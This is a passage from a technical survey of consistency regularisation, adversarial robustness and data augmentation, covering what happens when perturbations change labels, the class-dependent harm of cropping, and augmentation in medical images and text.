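In language models, a smoothness penalty has improved accuracy without separate normalisation. In *SMART*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, with a penalty that they trace to virtual adversarial training and TRADES. Words are discrete, so the method perturbs their vector representations by at most 0.00001 per coordinate. The method also limits how much each update changes the model's outputs, using a running average of the weights as in Mean Teacher.

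Together, the two parts raised accuracy on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 63.5% to 71.2%. On MNLI, a much larger test of the same skill, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.6%, and on a sentiment test it rose from 92.9% to 93.0%. The larger gain on RTE fits the idea that smoothing helps most when labelled data are scarce.

### Has the gap closed?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. On this test, the model of Carmon and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 59.5%, three points below their own estimate. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench models with that of ordinarily trained networks. The table shows the most robust model in each category. The last column averages the loss of clean accuracy over the robust models for which Bunzel found a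 published result for the same architecture with ordinary training.

| Dataset and attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 93.6 | 75.3 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 75.1 | 44.8 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 78.8 | 62.1 | 8.5 |

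The gap in clean accuracy has narrowed but not closed. The adversarially trained network in the earlier comparison had 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the leading model is far better on both. It is still 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifier, and the difference on ImageNet is 12.2 points. The gap has almost gone for attacks of length 0.5 on CIFAR-10, where the leading model is 0.2 points more accurate than an ordinary network of a related design.

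These figures are approximate because the ordinary networks come from papers with different training procedures, and the newest robust model in the comparison dates from 2024. (Bunzel also gives an average loss of 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 when related architectures are included. That is too high, because the comparison for the leading model uses a related network's accuracy on CIFAR-10.)

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on how much robustness one demands. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains a Wide ResNet on a mixture of clean images and attacks of several sizes. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.2%, about one percentage point below that of the ordinary network of the same design in Raghunathan and colleagues' comparison. Its accuracy was 89.0% under attacks of 1/255, 69.4% at 4/255 and 48.3% at 8/255, compared with the leading model's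 75.3%.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) relates it to the features that a model learns, as Tsipras and colleagues did. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites Nakkiran's alternative proposal that accuracy falls because the available classifiers are too simple to be both robust and accurate. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified form of the network design behind language models. It proves that, with unlimited data, adversarial training does not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs in one version of its Gaussian problem but reduces it by a fixed amount in the others, where collecting more data therefore cannot close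 the gap.

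## What happens when the perturbation changes the true label?

An upside-down 6 is a 9, so a perfect classifier has to change its answer when the image is rotated by 180 degrees. A consistency penalty raises its loss for doing so. Let μ be the probability that an input and its perturbed copy have different true labels. The argument from disagreement to error assumed that μ is zero. Without this assumption, we have to score each copy against its own true label. Let E₁ now be the error on copies scored this way. E₀ is still the error on originals, and D is still the disagreement rate.

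A perfect classifier disagrees with itself at rate μ. For any classifier,

μ ≤ E₀ + E₁ + D,

because if the true labels differ but the predictions do not, at least one prediction is wrong. A fully consistent classifier has D = 0, so its average error over originals and copies, (E₀ + E₁)/2, is at least μ/2.

Similarly, two correct predictions differ only if the true labels do, so D ≤ E₀ + E₁ + μ. Together the two inequalities give |D − μ| ≤ E₀ + E₁. Low error therefore requires a disagreement rate close to μ rather than zero. The bound can also be used to estimate μ before adding a penalty. For example, if an ordinary classifier has 2% error on both originals and copies and changes its answer for 20% of inputs, μ lies between 16% and 24%.

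### Sixes and nines

Suppose the ten digits are equally common, and a half-turn swaps 6s and 9s but leaves the class of every other digit unchanged. (This is a simplification, since an upside-down 4 is not a digit.) Then μ is 20%. A consistent classifier gives each 6 the same label as the 9 it turns into, so it is wrong on at least half of the 6s and 9s, or 10% of all digits.

Here the errors fall on ordinary images because 6s and 9s both occur naturally. If the data contained 6s but no 9s, a classifier could label the originals and their copies "6" and make all its mistakes on the copies. The bound applies to the average error over originals and copies, so generalisation error can fall below it when the copies never occur in practice.

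Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, prove a more general version. They group inputs that the transformations turn into one another. An invariant classifier must give every input in a group the same label. The best choice is the group's most probable label, so the error is at least the total probability of the other labels. If 6s make up 12% of the images and 9s 8%, the minimum error is 8%. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) contains an earlier bound of this kind. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) builds on the general bound to study how a wrong symmetry affects a model's confidence.

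When a group has many members, this bound can be much stronger than μ/2. *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data* (2021) uses a task in which handwritten 6s appear at every angle, and the network must answer "6" if the digit is within 90 degrees of upright and "9" otherwise. Two random rotations of one digit have different labels half the time, so μ/2 is 25%. But half of each group is labelled "6" and half "9", so the minimum error is 50%, and a network with built-in rotation invariance was right exactly half the time.

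Wang and colleagues also tested their bound on printed digits, using a network with built-in invariance to quarter-turns and reflections. The network reached 92.5% accuracy, above the bound's limit of 90%, probably because a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts. An ordinary network reached 96.6%. Nearly all of the difference in accuracy was on 6s and 9s, where the invariant network scored 63% and 76%, compared with about 95% and 96% for the ordinary network. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell most on 2s, from 98.6% to 91.8%, because a flipped 2 can look like a 5.

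A consistency penalty with a finite weight is less harmful than built-in invariance. Take a flexible network that learns from upright labelled 6s and 9s by squared error, and add w times the squared difference between its outputs for an image and its half-turned copy. By symmetry, it gives the correct digit the same probability p in both classes, and the loss per image is

2(1 − p)² + 2w(2p − 1)²,

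which is smallest at p = (1 + 2w)/(1 + 4w). With w = 1, p is 0.6. The predicted class stays correct at any finite weight, but the margin shrinks, and it shrinks further when labels are scarce. If only 8% of the images have labels and the penalty covers them all, the penalty counts 12.5 times as much, and p falls to 0.51. Ordinary augmentation would add each upside-down 6 with the label "6", which gives p = 0.5 and leaves the network no basis for telling the digits apart. The Π-model would suffer from both problems, because it also applies the labels to transformed copies.

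### How labels change

People who use these methods already choose their perturbations with the labels in mind. Laine and Aila followed the usual practice in supervised training: they mirrored and shifted CIFAR-10 images but only shifted SVHN digits. Mirroring a picture of a truck doesn't change its label, but a mirrored 2 is no longer a proper 2.

Whether a transformation is safe can depend on the class, as with the half-turn, which is harmless for 0 and 8. It can also depend on the size of the change, and the safe limit varies between inputs. A 6 tilted by 20 degrees is still a 6. *Variational Partial Group Convolutions for Input-Aware Partial Equivariance of Rotations and Color-Shifts* (2024) trains a network that learns to recognise a 6 only within 90 degrees of upright but a 7 at any angle. In virtual adversarial training, ε sets the size of the change, and perturbations at the best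 value for CIFAR-10 came close to corrupting the images.

Cropping can remove the labelled object. The standard random crop for ImageNet keeps as little as 8% of the image and then enlarges that piece to full size. A crop from a photograph labelled "academic gown" may show only the mortarboard, which is a separate class.

Near a true class boundary, a tiny perturbation can change the label. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the class changes at 0.5, and the perturbation moves each input by r to the left or right at random. Only inputs within r of the boundary can cross it, and half of them move towards it, so μ = r. If few inputs lie near the boundary, μ is smaller, which is why the expansion theorem assumes well-separated classes.

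Some inputs have no single true label. If 90% of people would call a photograph a cat, but only 60% would after it is cropped, the ideal output changes even though the most likely class does not. For real-valued targets, Wang and colleagues prove that the squared error of an invariant model is at least the variance of the true output within each group. Here, the best single output for both versions of the photograph is 0.75, which gives a squared error of 0.0225 on each. Penalising changes in the predicted probabilities therefore introduces error, although penalising changes in the predicted class would not.

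In text, a small edit can reverse the meaning, so the number of altered words is a poor guide to whether the label still holds. *Batch Aggregation* (2025) lists four simple, common operations: replacing words with synonyms, and inserting, swapping or deleting words at random. Deleting "not" from a film review can turn a complaint into praise. *Sentence Smith* (2025) makes such changes deliberately, by parsing a sentence, altering its structure and generating a similar-looking sentence with a different meaning. Human annotators agreed that the meaning had changed in all but one or two cases.

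### Higher average accuracy, lower accuracy for some classes

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with increasingly severe crops. They lowered the minimum share of the image a crop could keep from 100% to 8%, and averaged results over 20 networks at each setting. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. When they froze these networks and trained only a new final layer to recognise 10,000 species, cropping during the original training also reduced accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%.

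To see at what point cropping loses the label, researchers gave cropped images to six networks that others had trained. The networks could recognise some classes from 8% of the image, but their accuracy on others began to fall when about half the image was gone. A crop that preserves the label in one class can therefore destroy it in another.

It is less clear how many classes suffer. In a statistical test at the 95% level, 4.5% of classes failed to benefit from cropping, but about 5% would fail by chance even if cropping had no effect on any class. The result at the 99% level is stronger, since 2.6% of classes failed and only 1% would be expected to by chance. Two newer architectures showed less harm, with 0.1% and 1.0% of classes failing at the 95% level.

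Changed labels cannot be the whole explanation either. Weight decay never alters an image, but it failed the same test for 30.3% of classes with ResNet-50. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that regularisation in general can favour some classes over others.

Some of the apparent harm comes from the labels used for testing. In *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023) repeated the cropping experiment and scored it with a second set of labels, in which human annotators had approved every plausible class for each image. On the 50 classes that lost the most accuracy, the average drop shrank from 5 percentage points to 1. The number of classes with a drop of more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37. For "barn spider", accuracy under the original labels fell from 63% to 47%, but under the new labels the most severe crops gave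 the highest accuracy.

Kirichenko and colleagues then examined which classes the networks confused. About 16% of the confusions were between nearly identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Another 21% involved objects that often appear together, such as a gown and a mortarboard, and 53% involved similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. The remaining 10% were between unrelated classes, such as "bath towel" and "pillow". Better labels resolve most confusions between nearly identical classes, but calling a wok a frying pan is still an error.

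When crops spoil the images of one class, accuracy often falls on a different class. A severe crop of a car may show only a wheel but keeps the label "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. Accuracy then falls on "wheel", even if its own images are never cropped. This explains why, when Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images from the classes that cropping harmed, accuracy on those classes still fell at the same rate.

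Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder crops for the classes that the network had begun to predict too often, such as "car":

| ImageNet accuracy (%) | All classes | 50 most affected | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe crops for every class | 76.8 | 53.9 | 78.0 |
| Milder crops for every class | 74.7 | 59.1 | 75.5 |
| No crops for the harmed classes | 76.1 | 43.0 | 77.9 |
| Milder crops for 50 over-predicted classes | 76.7 | 56.3 | 77.8 |

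Using milder crops for every class helped the affected classes most but lowered average accuracy by 2.1 points. Changing the crops for only the 50 over-predicted classes achieved nearly half of that gain and lowered average accuracy by 0.1 points. ImageNet's validation images were used both to choose these classes and to measure accuracy, so the benefit on new images may be smaller.

Later studies have found similar effects in other settings. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines methods that blend two images. *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026) compares an image classifier's accuracy on common and rare breeds. Traditional augmentation widened the accuracy gap by 15.7% from a baseline of 12.8 percentage points, and the gap widened with all three random seeds.

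### When people see a new class and the network does not

A network can be too invariant even without a consistency penalty. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an invertible network, which means the input can be reconstructed exactly from the network's internal values. One part of these values holds the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the class scores from one image with the remaining values from another, and ran the network backwards to produce a new image. It looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as it gave the first.

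The network's error on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 29.5%, about the same as well-known networks of the time. A search by gradient descent found similar images for a standard ResNet-152, so the failure is not limited to invertible networks. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute it to the usual classification loss, which does not push a network to use every feature that distinguishes the classes once a few suffice. Their remedy is to train a second classifier to predict the class from the ignored values, while training the main network to keep class information out of those values.

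Training for robustness can make this worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits so that people would see a different digit. For each of 100 test images, an algorithm found the most similar training image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the test image to look more like it, within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an edit counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

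When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the algorithm succeeded on 21% of the images. At 0.4, the algorithm succeeded on 37% and the hand-made edits on 88%. These limits are common in MNIST research, but they allow clearly visible changes. A limit of 0.5 would be enough to turn every image the same uniform grey.

On the images that people relabelled at the 0.3 limit, an ordinary network's predictions matched the new label 33% of the time, while those of a network adversarially trained to withstand changes of 0.3 never did. There were only about 20 such images, but the pattern was the same in other tests. When the edits changed a few pixels by any amount, the ordinary network matched people's labels on 80% of the relabelled images and the adversarially trained one on 56%. A network trained to withstand perturbations of total length 2 matched them on only 27%. Virtual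 adversarial training also worked best on MNIST at that length, although its training loss was different. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported that robust networks are more vulnerable to such edits than ordinary ones.

A mathematical guarantee of robustness does not help if it covers changes that alter the class. One network was proven to classify at least 87% of the test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, but in the proof "correctly" means matching the original image's label. On the 100 automatically altered images, the network's predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but the labels people gave only 63% of the time. On the hand-made edits, its predictions matched people's labels 12% of the time.

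The ordinary test error does not show any of this. Tramèr and colleagues explain that MNIST contains clean, centred digits, with few images between the classes, so a network can be invariant over too large a distance and still classify the test set well. It can also rely on features that happen to predict the class in this dataset. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, but presumably not in handwriting generally. Training on small rotations and shifts as well as pixel changes made the robust networks agree with people more often, but still less often than an ordinary network did.

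Distance in pixel space does not match what people see. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a photograph by the same distance as noise that nobody would notice. A network that ignores all changes of that size misses the pineapple, while one that responds to some of them may respond to the noise. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always ranks images of the same class as closer is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Using a single ε for all inputs therefore always involves a compromise between ignoring noise and detecting changes of class.

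### Fitting the invariance to the data

Making every perturbation smaller lowers μ, but it also weakens the invariance constraint, as happened with the milder crops. Even a false invariance can lower error when labels are scarce, as in the least-squares example, so the best perturbation size may still change some labels.

A network can instead learn which transformations to ignore. *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data* lets each layer learn its own range of rotations and whether to treat mirror images alike. This raised accuracy on the 6-or-9 task from 50% to 100%. Compared with layers that have full rotation invariance built in, it raised accuracy from 86.6% to 89.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.6% to 57.3% on CIFAR-100, using 16 sampled rotations. There was almost no difference on digits that appear at every angle. Learning one range for the whole network did much worse on CIFAR-10, at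 82.5%. *Variational Partial Group Convolutions for Input-Aware Partial Equivariance of Rotations and Color-Shifts* lets the range also depend on the input, but this brought no clear gain on CIFAR-10, apparently because the images there do not differ enough in how far they can be rotated without changing the label.

*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) tries to reduce the differences in accuracy between classes by treating training as a two-player game. It reports smaller differences on five datasets.

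If one knows how a transformation changes the label, the penalty can require that change. A function is equivariant if its output changes in a prescribed way when its input does. For half-turned digits, the penalty would be

‖f(Tx) − P f(x)‖²,

where T turns the image and P exchanges the probabilities of 6 and 9. If the network gives an image 0.8 for "6" and 0.2 for "9", the target for the turned copy is 0.2 and 0.8. A perfect classifier then has no penalty on these digits.

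The prescribed change in output can be wrong. Wang and colleagues trained an equivariant robot controller, which mirrors its action whenever the scene is mirrored. This is right for stacking one block on another but wrong for sorting, where the red cube must always go to the left. If a fraction c of the tasks is stacking, the success rate can be at most 0.5 + 0.5c, and the measured rate followed this limit closely. In another sorting task, shades of grey marked the left and right sides of the workspace, so no mirrored scene occurred in the data and the bound allowed perfect performance. The equivariant controller still succeeded only 71.5% of the time, against 99.5% for an ordinary one, because it could distinguish left from right only by learning the shades.

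Another option is to soften the label, for example by lowering the target probability for an object's class when a crop removes most of the object. However, according to *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025), this helps less when training combines many kinds of augmentation, as the best current methods do.

Confidence thresholds remove uncertain pseudo-labels, but they do not test whether the strong perturbation preserved the label. Suppose that a network trained with FixMatch assigns a 97% probability to "car" for the weakly altered copy of an image, but the strongly altered copy contains only a wheel. The image passes the threshold, and training teaches the network to classify the wheel as a car.

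### Medical images and text

In a medical scan, the evidence for a diagnosis may occupy very few pixels. *Keep the Core* (2025) points out that augmentations that blank out part of an image suit photographs, where much of the information is redundant, but can hide a small lesion completely. The scan then looks healthy but is still labelled as diseased. According to *DINO-MX* (2025), studies of CT scans often replace colour jitter and solarisation, which inverts bright pixels, with added noise and changes of brightness. *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025), a survey of methods that outline organs and lesions, warns that many standard augmentations make no clinical sense, and that consistency between weakly and strongly augmented copies does not guarantee good pseudo-labels.

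Several methods try to protect the important pixels. *IPF-RDA* (2025) describes an earlier method, KeepAugment, that leaves the most important pixels unchanged. It finds them with a saliency map, which estimates how much each pixel affects the prediction. *MedDiffuseMix* (2026) inserts content from another scan of the same class only where saliency is low, then checks that the salient regions are preserved. Both methods depend on a network that already focuses on the right regions. *Keep the Core* argues that saliency maps are unreliable and at best show where a model focuses. It instead identifies important regions by how easily changes there alter the prediction.

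Han, Tu and Li (2021) argue in *Explanation Consistency Training* that consistency works for text only if the perturbation leaves the causes of the label intact. They trained a classifier to tell surgeons from other physicians using 100 labelled biographies and 17,529 unlabelled ones. Most surgeons in the data were men, so gender was a misleading clue. Their perturbation replaced the words the model attended to most, which often determine the label.

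| Accuracy (%) | Original test texts | Gendered words neutralised |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 92.6 | 72.7 |
| Consistent predictions | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Consistent attention | 94.0 | 77.8 |
| Both | 89.4 | 79.9 |

Requiring consistent predictions lowered scores by nearly 18 points on the original texts and raised them by less than 2 on the neutral ones. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on gendered words. That explanation doesn't fit well with the second row, where neutralising those words made almost no difference. The drop could equally come from removing the words that identify a surgeon. Requiring the model to attend to the same positions in both versions worked better on both tests.

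Language models now write many of the altered texts, and their prompts determine how much can change. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) compares augmentation methods for datasets in which some classes are rare, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. One of its prompts specifies a paraphrase with exactly the same meaning and emotional tone. Another specifies a new sentence from the same category, which gives more variety but relies on the model to produce a sentence that belongs to that category.

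People can check a sample of the altered examples by hand. *Structure-Preserving Document-Level Data Augmentation via Discourse Parsing* (2026) rearranges whole documents and adapts the labels to match. It reports a manual check of 100 altered examples from each of two tasks, which judged the labels valid for 96 in summarisation and 89 in question answering. The failure rates of 4% and 11% serve as μ for labels that change with the text. With 100 examples, the standard errors are about 2 and 3 percentage points, so a check of this size can distinguish a failure rate of 4% from 20%, but not reliably from 8%.
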